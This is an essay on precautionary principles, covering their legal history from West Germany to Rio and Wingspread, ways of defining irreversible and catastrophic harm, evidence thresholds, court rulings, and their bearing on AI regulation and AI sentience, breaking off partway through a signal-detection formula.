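# Precautionary principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm, and whether they can guide AI deployment

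## What a precautionary principle says and how its versions differ

A precautionary principle is a rule for deciding what to do about an activity that might cause serious harm when scientists cannot yet tell whether it will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives "better safe than sorry" as the usual summary, and asbestos as an example of what goes wrong without such a rule. Regulators disregarded the chance that asbestos caused lung disease because nobody had proved the causal link. By the time researchers proved it, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The idea developed in environmental law and later spread to other fields. Some people now want it applied to artificial intelligence. The Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, responded in 2019 that AI should fall under an "innovation principle" instead, according to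 the economist Kim Kaivanto's *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025).

There is no single precautionary principle. Kaivanto puts the number of definitions above twenty, and Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and one of the idea's best-known critics, writes in *Precautions & nature* that they are not compatible with one another. What a precautionary principle requires therefore depends a good deal on its exact wording.

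### From West Germany to Rio

In 1971 the West German government made the *Vorsorgeprinzip* (roughly, the principle of taking care in advance) one of the foundations of its first environmental programme. According to *The Precautionary Principle* (Cousy 1996), it began as a vague political maxim that meant something close to prevention. The government's 1976 environmental report made it more specific by requiring environmental policy to protect natural resources and use them sparingly, in addition to warding off imminent dangers and repairing damage.

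German lawyers gradually came to distinguish the duty to prevent danger, which applies when damage is probable, from the duty of *Vorsorge*, which applies earlier, on a mere suspicion of danger. *Vorsorge* covers, for instance, an emission that is harmless by itself but could become dangerous in combination with other pollution. The German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt) still uses this distinction. According to its *Precautionary principle*, plausible or serious indications of a risk are enough for the state to act, and whoever causes the risk must then refute them. The agency leaves the response to legislators, who can choose any proportionate measure, from collecting more information to banning a substance.

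The idea reached international politics through efforts to protect the North Sea. In November 1987, ministers from eight governments and a member of the European Commission met in London and agreed the declaration published as OSPAR's *Second International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea* (1987). Its provisions varied in strictness. The ministers accepted that the most dangerous substances "may require action" before there is "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link. They also committed themselves to cutting emissions of persistent, toxic substances with the best available technology, especially where there was "reason to assume" that harm was likely, and aimed to cut total inputs by about half between 1985 and 1995. The rule on dumping was much stricter: from the start of 1989, nobody was to dump material in the North Sea unless there was no practical alternative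 on land and someone could show the competent international bodies that the material posed "no risk to the marine environment".

Ministers from 34 countries took up the idea again at Bergen, Norway, in 1990. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Groundwater Protection in Selected Countries* counts this meeting as the first international statement of the principle, overlooking the earlier one in London. The Bergen sentence, which Cousy quotes in French, is close to the one governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro two years later, but it does not mention cost and uses the milder "should not" instead of Rio's "shall not".

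### Reading the Rio sentence

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the most widely known version, though nearly every phrase in it is open to interpretation. It commits states to apply the precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities". Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as their reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

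The declaration applies to harm that is "serious *or* irreversible", so it covers a serious but repairable oil spill and, read literally, a permanent change that hardly matters. A French bill that Cousy cites used "serious *and* irreversible", which would exclude the oil spill. The declaration defines neither adjective and sets no minimum probability for a threat.

Science seldom reaches full certainty about anything. Principle 15 says that governments do not need it before they act, but does not specify how much evidence they do need. The principle clearly rules out a minister's objection that the evidence is incomplete, but it is much less clear whether it rules out the objection that there is hardly any evidence at all.

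Kaivanto distinguishes two readings of "cost-effective". Suppose a filter costs €10 million. On a benefit-cost reading, the filter passes if the harm it averts is worth more than €10 million. On the other reading, the target is already fixed, say a 50% cut in some pollutant, and the filter passes if nothing else reaches that target for less money. Kaivanto prefers the benefit-cost reading, partly because the alternative assumes that everyone would pay the same amount for each unit of protection. But the benefit-cost reading requires an estimate of what the averted harm is worth, and scientific uncertainty makes that hard to produce. Even if a government may no longer use scientific doubts as an excuse for delay, those doubts can still lead to a low estimate of the benefits.

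The words about capabilities let poorer states do less. They fit with Principle 7 of the declaration, under which states have "common but differentiated responsibilities", and Principle 11, which recognises that one country's standards may impose unwarranted costs on another. O'Riordan and Cameron (1994), in *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle*, also connect the phrase with the idea that those who have already done the most ecological damage owe the most caution. That idea was only beginning to emerge in law when they wrote.

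Article 3(3) of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, also from 1992, contains a very similar sentence. It is firmer in that it adds a positive instruction that the parties "should take precautionary measures" against the causes of climate change. It is softer in that it replaces "shall not" with "should not" and says the measures ought to secure global benefits "at the lowest possible cost". That last phrase fits the fixed-target reading of cost-effectiveness better than it fits Kaivanto's.

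Principle 15 therefore removes one excuse for delay, but it doesn't require a government to act or specify how. A finance ministry could comply with it and still shelve a cost-effective flood barrier because it wants the money for hospitals or because a neighbouring state refuses to cooperate. Kaivanto reads the principle more strictly, as requiring cost-effective measures to go ahead without postponement. The two readings differ less if "cost-effective" already accounts for every cost, including the forgone spending on hospitals, because no good reason to wait would remain. But in that case the benefit-cost analysis determines the measure, and the principle adds only a reminder to include uncertain harms in the analysis.

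### Wingspread, and proof of safety first

In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American advocacy group, brought 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists to the Wingspread conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. They believed that existing regulation, especially when it relied on risk assessment, had failed to protect people and the environment. The resulting *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* calls for precautionary measures when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if some causal links are "not fully established scientifically". It adds that the activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

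Kaivanto notes that the Wingspread wording, unlike Rio's, does not mention costs or national capabilities and is not limited to serious or irreversible harm. The Wingspread group wanted corporations, communities and individuals to be precautionary in "all human endeavors", whereas Rio's Principle 15 binds states. The group also said that those applying the principle must do so openly, include the people who may suffer the harm, and examine the full range of alternatives, "including no action".

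A burden of proof settles who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. For example, if studies of a new pesticide neither show harm nor rule it out, the company may sell it when the public carries the burden, but faces a ban or restrictions when the burden is its own. The statement does not, however, set a standard of proof, which is the level the company's evidence would have to reach. In SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle*, the convener's account, those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness", which sounds strict but still sets no standard. Kaivanto finds the word "should" ambiguous too. It could express a duty to take precautions whatever they cost, or merely the view that precautions are desirable among a government's many obligations. He thinks the participants meant a duty, but concedes that the text alone does not show this.

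Other advocates have been blunter. In a 2002 statement that Kaivanto quotes, the environmental campaigner Brent Blackwelder wanted activities with a risk of significant damage stopped "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Taken literally, this requires complete certainty of safety. That is a stricter standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal courts, which Kaivanto places above 99% but short of 100%. The London ministers had made a similar demand in their dumping clause, but only for one activity, which they already wanted to end.

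### The parts of a precautionary principle

Cousy recommends separating the question of when precaution is needed from the question of what it then involves. The first question can usefully be split in two. Every version of the principle has a *harm condition*, which is the kind of harm that triggers it, and a *knowledge condition*, which is how much evidence of that harm it requires. The *remedy* is what the decision-maker must do once both conditions are met.

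The table sets out the main versions in these terms. For the OSPAR Convention, the treaty that protects the north-east Atlantic, it uses the summary in OSPAR's *Precautionary Principle*. It also includes two narrower principles that Sunstein has proposed, one for irreversible harm and one for catastrophic harm.

| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, Rio Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty; no minimum | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
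| United Nations, climate convention | Serious or irreversible damage from climate change | Less than full scientific certainty; no minimum | Take precautionary measures, at the lowest possible cost |
| OSPAR Convention | Harm from human activities in the marine environment | Reasonable grounds for concern | Take preventive measures |
| SEHN, Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, with some causal links not fully established | Take precautionary measures; the proponent carries the burden of proof |
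| Blackwelder's safety-first demand | Significant damage to health or the environment | A risk whose nature or likelihood is uncertain | Stop the activity until evidence shows the damage will not occur |
| Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle | Irreversible harm | Too little known now, more expected later | Pay a price now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later |
| Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle | The worst outcomes | Probability low or unknown | Take special precautions against those outcomes |

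Most writers sort such versions into weak and strong. A weak version holds only that uncertainty does not justify postponing worthwhile protection, and Rio is the standard example. A strong version, with Wingspread as the standard example, requires protection or puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The labels are useful, but Ahteensuu (2022), in *Weak and Strong Interpretations of the Precautionary Principle in the Risk Management*, argues that the distinction is ambiguous, and the table supports this. A principle can be demanding in one column and relaxed in the next. The OSPAR wording makes the remedy obligatory but first requires reasonable grounds. The German rule can shift the burden of proof and still leave the response unspecified. The philosopher Orri Stefánsson, in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, considers a formulation by the risk researcher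 Terje Aven stronger than Rio's solely because its remedy is not limited to cost-effective measures.

### Expected value, risk and deep uncertainty

Judging these versions requires some decision theory. The *expected value* of a choice is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a factory has a 1% chance of causing €500 million of damage and a 99% chance of causing none, the expected loss is (0.01 × €500 million) + (0.99 × €0), or €5 million. For someone who cares only about the average, equipment that removes the danger entirely is worth buying at €3 million but not at €8 million.

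Calculating that sum requires a probability. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight used *risk* for cases where we can calculate the probability and *uncertainty* for cases where we can't. An insurer with records of 10,000 similar tanker voyages, 20 of which ended in a spill, faces a risk in this sense, because it can estimate the chance of a spill at 0.2% and price a policy accordingly.

*Deep uncertainty* is the state in which nobody can defend a single probability for the outcomes that matter. The legal scholar Daniel Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, illustrates it with two models of the same decision. One model gives an expected harm of $1 billion and the other $10 billion, and no one knows which is right, or even how likely each is to be right. Suppose a precaution would prevent the harm for $4 billion. If *p* is the probability that the $10 billion model is correct, the expected harm in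 billions is 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 9*p*. This exceeds the precaution's cost only when *p* is greater than one third, and nobody knows whether it is.

Writers disagree about whether precaution covers risks with known probabilities or only uncertainty. Cousy, following the economist Christian Gollier, assigns prevention to risk and precaution to uncertainty. On his view, the owner of the factory with a known 1% chance of disaster doesn't need a precautionary principle and can decide by calculation. But the German lawyers he describes had included low-probability accidents under precaution, and Kaivanto also allows the weak version to cover both risk and uncertainty.

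The factory also shows why critics call the weak version empty. The damage was uncertain, but the expected loss was still €5 million. People who reason in expected values already count uncertain harms, so the Rio sentence adds nothing to what they do. Sunstein does not mean it as praise when he writes of weak versions "to which no reasonable person could object". One reply is that governments are not always reasonable, and an obvious rule is still worth having if people keep breaking it. Regulators did wait for proof about asbestos, and O'Riordan and Cameron observed in 1994 that in international affairs the principle served mostly to justify doing something instead of pleading uncertainty. But this reply defends the weak version only as a way to criticize negligence, and the weak version gives little help to a government that is already trying to weigh an uncertain harm.

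Critics make the opposite complaint about strong versions, that they forbid too much. Regulation carries its own dangers, so a rule that blocks every course of action until someone has shown it to be harmless would also block regulation. Sunstein writes that the principle ends up "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". The philosopher Daniel Steel treats the two complaints as a single "dilemma objection". The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* summarizes the objection as the claim that weak versions are vacuous and strong ones refute themselves.

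## Deciding which harms count as irreversible or catastrophic

A harm condition is useful only if it separates some harms from others, and "irreversible" doesn't obviously do that. Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) points out that time runs in one direction, so every loss is irreversible in some sense. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If a government delays an Alaskan oil project for five years, nobody can use that oil during those years. A regulator who took the word literally would find an irreversible loss in every option, including doing nothing, and couldn't tell which activities call for special caution.

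Whether a harm counts as irreversible also depends on how one describes the act. If a state builds a highway in upstate New York in May, nobody can change what happened on that land that month, but the state can tear up the highway later. Sunstein thinks environmentalists mean something narrower by irreversibility, roughly a large and permanent, or nearly permanent, worsening of environmental conditions. He offers two ways to make this more precise, one from economics and one from ethics.

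### Lost flexibility and unique losses

In the economic sense, a harm is irreversible when undoing it is impossible or very expensive. Sunstein takes his main example from a 1974 paper by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in which an authority must either preserve a redwood forest or open it to clear-cutting. If the authority preserves the forest this year, it can still allow logging next year, but it can't bring the forest back once it has been cut. While the authority is still learning what the forest is worth, being able to decide later has a value of its own, called quasi-option value.

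On the ethical reading, a harm is irreversible when it destroys something unique, with no real substitute. People who mourn the extinction of a species of tiger don't think a large enough payment would make up for it. Sunstein adds that unique things are not infinitely valuable, since people will pay only so much to protect an endangered species. An authority can therefore use the ethical reading to identify the kind of loss it faces, but not to decide how much to spend on preventing it, and Sunstein admits that the reading is hard to put into practice.

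The two readings can classify the same harm differently. Suppose a company diverts a wild river for 20 years, after which engineers can rebuild the old channel at modest cost and bring back the water, fish and scenery. The harm is reversible on the economic reading. But some people value a wild river for its origins and history, and they would call the loss irreversible because they see the rebuilt channel as an artificial watercourse that only looks like the river. Conversely, economists treat spending as irreversible when a firm can't recover the money, as with advertising or factory upgrades, even though nothing unique has disappeared.

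Sunstein applies the economic reading to climate change and the ethical one to extinction. But the ethical reading is also too broad. Every field and car park has a history that nobody can reproduce, so uniqueness alone excludes almost as little as the passage of time does, and somebody still has to decide which unique things matter.

### Irreparable harm in American courts

Judges in the United States have applied a similar test for decades. They normally grant a preliminary injunction, which halts an activity while a case is under way, only if the plaintiff is likely to suffer "irreparable harm" without it. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs, or when the available remedies are not enough.

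Some appeals courts used to presume that environmental harm was irreparable, even when an agency had only failed to study the effects of its plans as the National Environmental Policy Act requires. The Supreme Court rejected this presumption in the 1980s, but it also said that money can seldom remedy environmental injury adequately and that such injury is often permanent or long-lasting. Sunstein considers this remark too simple, though he sees the ethical reading in the part about money.

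Irreparable harm alone has never been enough for an injunction. In a dispute over the Navy's use of sonar in training, the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that the balance of interests strongly favoured the Navy, though it did not question the importance of the plaintiffs' ecological interests. Courts also do not treat every restriction as permanent. In a case about a federal rule on roadless forests, an appeals court held that restrictions on human intervention "are not usually irreparable", according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's summary. This is presumably because a later government can lift them.

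In a 1989 opinion, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, observed that officials are less willing to abandon a project that is nearly complete than one that has just begun, and suggested that people may have a deep-rooted reluctance to tear down what they have built. A half-finished dam may stay in place even if it would be physically easy to remove. An authority judging whether a harm is reversible therefore has to ask whether anyone will reverse it, as well as whether anyone could.

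### What "or" does in the Rio wording

The phrase "serious or irreversible" appears not only in the Rio Declaration but also in Australia's federal environmental statute, as quoted by the law firm Maddocks, and in a San Francisco ordinance quoted by Sunstein. Read literally, it covers any irreversible loss, including that of a wisdom tooth or a tiny forest with no wildlife, though Sunstein sees no case for special precautions against either. It also covers serious harm that can be reversed, such as a leak that closes a city's water supply for three months, even if engineers can restore the supply completely.

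The French bill's "and" would exclude both the tiny forest and the leak. It would also give developers an incentive to argue that damage is reversible, because a developer who persuades the authority of this escapes the principle, however great the damage. Under "or", the developer would still have to show that the damage isn't serious.

Sunstein also considers the idea that irreversibility makes a harm more serious. Pollution that kills 200 people is worse than pollution that makes 200 people ill, partly because the dead do not recover. But if irreversibility matters only in this way, the words "or irreversible" add nothing to the principle, because every irreversible harm that counts is already serious.

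An authority can keep both words useful by setting a lower threshold for permanent harm. Suppose it grades the size of each harm from 0 to 10, and acts on recoverable harms graded 7 or higher and permanent harms graded 4 or higher. The water leak, at 7, qualifies, and the loss of the tiny forest, at 1, doesn't. The loss of a medium-sized forest, at 5, qualifies only because it is permanent. Rio's text doesn't include such a scale, but this is probably the most sensible way to apply it.

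### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

A two-level bar like this still assumes that someone can sort harms into permanent and recoverable ones. Sunstein doubts that a clear line exists and suggests asking what it would cost to undo the harm. How long recovery takes and how much of the earlier state returns also matter.

In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 91 scientific articles in which irreversibility or reversibility played a substantial part, and found that 74.7% contained no definition of either concept. They distinguish categorical irreversibility, where no return is possible at all, from relative irreversibility, where no return is possible within some period. Extinction is the usual example of the categorical kind, although supporters of "de-extinction" technology claim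 that they could reverse it.

When irreversibility is defined relative to a period of time, the choice of period can decide whether a change counts as irreversible. Buhr and colleagues reproduce two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. In its fifth assessment report, the IPCC called a change irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took. In the sixth, it compared the recovery time with "the time scale of interest" instead. If a lake became polluted over 5 years and needed 60 years to recover, the pollution would be irreversible by the older definition but reversible by the newer one for someone interested in the next few centuries. If an ice sheet took 2,000 years to melt and 2,000 years to regrow, its loss would be reversible by the older definition but irreversible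 by the newer one for anyone planning a century ahead. Both definitions count only natural recovery, so a clean-up crew that could restore the lake in two years would not change either result.

The share restored depends on the point of comparison. Buhr and colleagues quote a group of climate modellers who studied "overshoot", in which the world emits too much carbon dioxide and later removes the excess. The modellers counted part of the climate system as reversible if it ended up within the normal fluctuations of a world that had never overshot. That world had already warmed, and the modellers stressed that their definition did not imply that anyone could reverse its warming.

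A cut-off that an authority picks for convenience can therefore settle a case without anyone noticing. Suppose a port expansion would destroy a wetland that a restoration programme could bring back in 40 years, with 80% of its species. If the authority uses a 25-year cut-off because its permits last 25 years, the loss counts as irreversible. With a 50-year cut-off, the same loss counts as reversible, unless the authority also requires 90% of the species to return.

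The choice of cut-off also involves values. Buhr and colleagues note that two influential studies of climate tipping points use a "political" time horizon of less than 100 years and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. They want the choice of horizon to be open to democratic debate. They also observe that "irreversible" can simply mean that the people involved have decided repair would cost too much. A spill that a rich country would clean up might thus be permanent in a poor one. Neil Manson's *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks whether each purely describes a change or partly evaluates it. A judgment that repair is too expensive is clearly partly evaluative.

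### How one court judged seriousness

A dispute over mobile phone antennas led an Australian judge to set out the relevant factors in some detail. Telstra, a telecommunications company, wanted to put two antennas on the roof of a recreation club in Cheltenham, a Sydney suburb with poor coverage. Residents feared the radiation would harm their health, and Hornsby Shire Council refused permission even though its own officers had recommended approval. Telstra appealed to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales.

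Chief Judge Brian Preston decided *Telstra v Hornsby* in March 2006. He held that the precautionary principle applies only when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and also scientific uncertainty about it. Bateman and Cashmere (2006), in *Getting connected with the precautionary principle*, list seven factors that he suggested for judging the threat:

- its spatial scale, from local to international
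- the magnitude of the possible impacts on natural and human systems
- the perceived value of the threatened environment
- how soon the impacts would come and how long they would last
- how manageable they would be, given the available means and whether people would accept those means
- the level of public concern, and whether that concern has a rational or scientific basis
- whether the impacts are reversible and, if so, how long reversal would take and how difficult and expensive it would be

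Preston treated reversibility as a matter of degree and made it one consideration among several. His list accommodates both of Sunstein's readings, since the expense of reversal fits the economic one and the perceived value of the environment can include its uniqueness. But the list doesn't weight its factors. A small, permanent loss of a treasured place would score high on some and low on others, so two careful judges could reach opposite conclusions about it.

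Preston never had to use the listed factors to classify a borderline harm in the antenna case, because he found no evidence of a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Expert witnesses had told the court that the radiation "would not conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect". According to UNEP's (2006) summary of the case, the emissions met the adopted safety standard and the court approved the antennas subject to conditions.

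Regulators elsewhere use similar criteria. Malta's Environment and Resources Authority lists a habitat's or species' capacity for natural regeneration as one factor in judging how significant damage is.

### Catastrophic harm

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, separates his precautionary principle for catastrophic harm from the one for irreversible harm, and his reasons for the catastrophic principle do not require the harm to be permanent. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, and that politicians delay when precaution has immediate costs but its benefits come much later. He also relies on the distinction between risk and uncertainty. A government could neglect a vast but temporary disaster for any of these reasons.

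Three features help distinguish a catastrophe from a merely permanent harm: how much damage it does, how many places it affects at once, and how likely recovery is. Harm that affects many places at once can be harder to recover from. A flooded city can recover with help from cities that stayed dry, but if every city floods at the same time, there may be nobody left to send help.

| Harm | Scale | Spread | Recovery | Irreversible? | Catastrophic? |
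|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beetle species dies out in its only valley | Small | One valley | None | Yes | No |
| A city loses its water supply for three months | Large | One city | Complete | No | No, though it is serious |
| Harvests fail on several continents for a year | Enormous | Most of the world | Farming recovers within years | Depends on the unit | Yes |
| Civilization collapses for good | Enormous | The whole world | None | Yes | Yes |

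Whether the failed harvests count as irreversible again depends on how the harm is described. Each death from starvation is irreversible, but the societies affected may recover after a terrible decade. An authority that considers only whether society recovers could conclude that an irreversibility trigger doesn't cover millions of deaths. But if it counts each death separately, the trigger also covers every fatal road accident.

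A catastrophe trigger has the opposite gap. It doesn't cover small irreversible losses, such as the loss of the beetle, or small losses that add up. A government could approve the draining of a thousand small wetlands one at a time, none of them a catastrophe, and end up with no wetlands. Permanent global collapse is both irreversible and catastrophic, and arguments about ruin focus on it because no later success can make up for it.

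### A checklist for classifying a harm

1. Describe the harm and say who or what suffers it: a person, a species, a place or a whole society.
2. Choose the time horizon and the baseline before looking at the result, and give reasons for both.
3. Estimate the cost of undoing the harm, the time needed and the share that would come back. Say whether the estimates assume human help, who would pay and whether they are likely to go through with it.
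4. Ask whether something unique would still be missing after a successful restoration, and why it matters.
5. Check that a permanent harm is also large enough to justify special treatment.
6. Judge scale, spread and recovery separately, and add up similar harms from other projects.
7. Halve the cut-offs, then double them. If the classification changes, report the estimates instead of the label.

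## Deciding how much evidence of harm is enough

The lowest knowledge condition a precautionary principle could have is bare possibility, which requires a regulator to take precautions whenever nobody can rule out that an activity will cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Neil Manson calls this version the "catastrophe principle". He argues that it fails for the same reason as Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God in case unbelievers suffer forever after death. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) sets out the parallel. For all anyone knows, there is instead a god who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe out of caution. The mere possibility of this god is as good a reason not to believe as the mere possibility of Pascal's God is to believe.

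If the catastrophe principle applies whenever a catastrophe is merely possible, it can both require and forbid the same precaution. Suppose a company develops a drought-resistant wheat. The wheat might conceivably crossbreed with wild grasses and wreck the world's grasslands, so the principle requires a ban. But the ban might conceivably lead to a famine, then a war over food, then a nuclear exchange, so the principle also forbids the ban. There may well be far more evidence for one of these stories than the other, but a regulator who relies on that difference is no longer using bare possibility as the test.

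Requiring very strong evidence causes the opposite problem. Turner and Hartzell point out that the more evidence a regulator needs before calling something a threat, the less useful the principle is in the uncertain cases it is meant for. Intuition is not a safe substitute for evidence either. People long thought that forest fires always harmed the environment, but ecologists now disagree.

### Plausible mechanisms

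One common fix is to require a credible account of how the harm would happen. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* quotes a version that applies when there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which an activity could lead to a catastrophe. The wheat would probably meet this condition if botanists had seen similar crops crossbreed with wild grasses, but the chain of events from a ban to a nuclear war probably wouldn't.

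The philosopher David Resnik also requires threats to be plausible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he judges plausibility by criteria such as precedent, analogy and coherence, and he distinguishes it from probability, so a threat can be plausible even if we think it almost impossible. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, requires the outcomes to be "realistic", so whoever applies the rule has to make much the same judgment.

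A plausible mechanism shows only that harm could happen. People can describe mechanisms for many disasters, including some that would follow from regulation, so a regulator may still face plausible threats on both sides. Daniel Steel responds by adjusting how much evidence the principle requires. He first chooses a safety target, and then the least demanding knowledge condition under which the principle doesn't also forbid the precaution it recommends. If the mere possibility of harm is enough to rule out both the wheat and the ban, he requires stronger evidence until the principle rules out only one of them.

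For the economist Alan Randall, the amount of evidence required depends instead on the remedy. He would accept weaker evidence for a remedy that is likely to produce more evidence. Under this approach, a faint suspicion about the wheat could justify fenced test plots, while a permanent ban would need much more evidence.

### Minimum probabilities

Another repair is to ignore any harm whose probability falls below a fixed threshold, such as one in a million. Philosophers call this the *de minimis* principle, after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Kaivanto writes that most people now expect a reasonable precautionary principle to be compatible with it.

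Orri Stefánsson points out in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that without some such limit, any increase in catastrophic risk, however tiny, could outweigh any benefit. A government could not then approve a vaccine that raised the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion. But Stefánsson argues that the two kinds of limit that would prevent this each violate a condition that any good rule for choosing between risky policies should satisfy.

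Ignoring probabilities below a fixed cut-off also has more familiar problems. It treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing €1 million the same as a one-in-a-million chance of losing €10 trillion, although the expected losses are €1 and €10 million. Kaivanto makes the general objection that it is a mistake to apply a threshold to probabilities without considering the costs. Small risks also add up. If a government approves 1,000 independent activities, each with a one-in-two-million chance of causing a catastrophe, all fall below the one-in-a-million cut-off, but together they carry a risk of about one in 2,000.

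### What courts have required

Judges have mostly avoided setting a numerical threshold for evidence of harm. In *Pfizer v Council* (2002), the European Union's Court of First Instance considered a ban on the use of an antibiotic as an additive in animal feed. Pfizer, which made the antibiotic, claimed that the EU institutions had made errors in assessing the risk and had misapplied the precautionary principle. UNEP reports that the court rejected all of these claims. The court upheld the ban and also set out conditions for using the principle, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment (2002).

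Under *Pfizer v Council*, institutions can act without conclusive evidence that a risk is real, but they can't act on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". They must first carry out a risk assessment that considers how probable the harm is and how serious it would be. Manson's catastrophe principle would fail this test, because a regulator relying on it would have nothing to assess except that a disaster is conceivable.

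In a later case about pesticides, the EU's highest court said that lawmakers must ensure that authorities have enough information to assess the health risks adequately. *Fact or Fiction*, a commentary on the judgment, criticizes the court for not applying this standard concretely and for testing only whether the pesticide regulation was adequate in general. Leonelli, in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, treats the precautionary principle as a limit on the broad discretion that EU institutions otherwise have over risk. That limit is weak if courts don't examine the evidence closely.

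The Australian judge in *Telstra v Hornsby*, the case about mobile phone antennas, addressed the burden of proof more directly. On his approach, if there is scientific evidence of a serious or irreversible threat, and considerable uncertainty about it, the decision-maker assumes the threat is real and the developer must show that it doesn't exist or is negligible. The burden never shifted to Telstra because the judge found no such threat.

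This is milder than demanding that a developer prove safety before anyone has produced evidence of danger. It resembles a proposal that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri, in which opponents of an activity provide some evidence of serious or irreversible harm and its proponents provide information about the activity. Giving proponents part of the burden gives them a reason to investigate, whereas a company that can sell its product until someone else proves harm may prefer not to look for it.

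Courts can apply these tests to new technologies, but scientific disagreement alone isn't enough to meet them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, argues that because scientists still disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence, the threat could in theory require precautionary regulation. Under the *Pfizer* test, a regulator would also need an assessment of the disputed evidence.

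### When nobody can tell whether the bar has been met

All these repairs assume that a decision-maker can tell whether the evidence in a given case meets the threshold. McClelland (2026) argues in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* that this assumption fails for AI sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Several philosophers want people to take precautions that impose little burden for any AI with a significant chance of sentience. Jonathan Birch, one of them, asks whether the chance would be "irresponsible to ignore" rather than giving a number.

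McClelland replies that any estimate of this chance has a large margin of error. Researchers disagree about what counts as a sign of consciousness, how much weight each sign deserves, and whether signs that work for animals work for machines. If the threshold is 20%, and researchers can only say that a system's chance of sentience lies between 5% and 40%, the principle gives no answer. McClelland doubts that better measurement will help much, because he thinks consciousness is deeply resistant to scientific enquiry.

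Averaging over the range and comparing the average with 20% would require weights for the rival theories of consciousness, and people who disagree about the theories will disagree about the weights. The problem of deep uncertainty therefore also affects whether the principle applies at all.

A ban on building any AI whose consciousness is uncertain faces the same difficulty, because people also disagree about which systems are uncertain. For example, they disagree about whether we can confidently rule out consciousness in current language models. McClelland therefore suggests asking the easier question of whether a system has states that would feel good or bad *if* it were conscious. He compares this with colour vision in sharks. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so we know that they don't experience colour even if we don't know whether they are conscious.

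Answering the easier question only partly helps a precautionary principle. If a system lacks such states, no precautions are necessary, but if it has them, we must either protect every such system, including many that may not be conscious, or go back to estimating the chance of consciousness. McClelland prefers not to build systems with such states, though he admits that this could be a drawback if advanced AI turns out to need them.

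*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) warns against waiting for proof of AI consciousness before building the institutions to deal with it, because technologies are easiest to govern while they are new. This is compatible with much of what McClelland says. A government can train experts and plan ahead without deciding whether any particular system has passed a threshold, but a rule that restricts how companies use a system needs a way to identify the systems it covers.

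### Kaivanto's signal-detection model

In Kaivanto's method, the amount of evidence required depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be and how well the available science can tell a harmful activity from a safe one. The method comes from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about deciding whether noisy data contain a real signal.

A regulator can make two mistakes: blocking a safe activity (a *false alarm*) or allowing a harmful one (a *missed harm*). Researchers conventionally set the chance of a false alarm at 5%, whatever the consequences. This may suit scientists who want to keep false claims out of textbooks, but it can be a poor rule for deciding whether to allow a toxic chemical. Kaivanto describes the precautionary principle as a makeshift fix for this mismatch. He thinks nobody would need the principle if scientists reported probabilities and policymakers combined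 them with estimates of how bad each mistake would be.

The model begins with two hypotheses, that the activity is safe and that it is harmful. A study of the activity produces a score. Scores for safe activities form a bell curve centered on 0, and scores for harmful activities form a bell curve with the same spread but a higher average.

The *discriminability* of the science, written d′, is the gap between the two averages divided by the spread. A randomly chosen harmful activity scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one about 76% of the time when d′ is 1, about 56% of the time when d′ is 0.2, and 50% of the time when d′ is 0, which is no better than chance.

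Let *F* be the loss from a false alarm, meaning how much worse it is to block a safe activity than to allow it. Let *M* be the loss from a missed harm, meaning how much worse it is to allow a harmful activity than to block it. Kaivanto wants these losses to cover everything that matters to society, including the side effects of a ban and, within *M*, the value of being able to decide later with better science.

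The regulator blocks the activity if its score is above a cutoff, x\*. If *p* is the probability of harm before the study, and the spread of the scores is 1, the cutoff with the lowest expected cost is

x\* = [ln(F/M) + ln((1 − p)/p)] / d′ + d′/2

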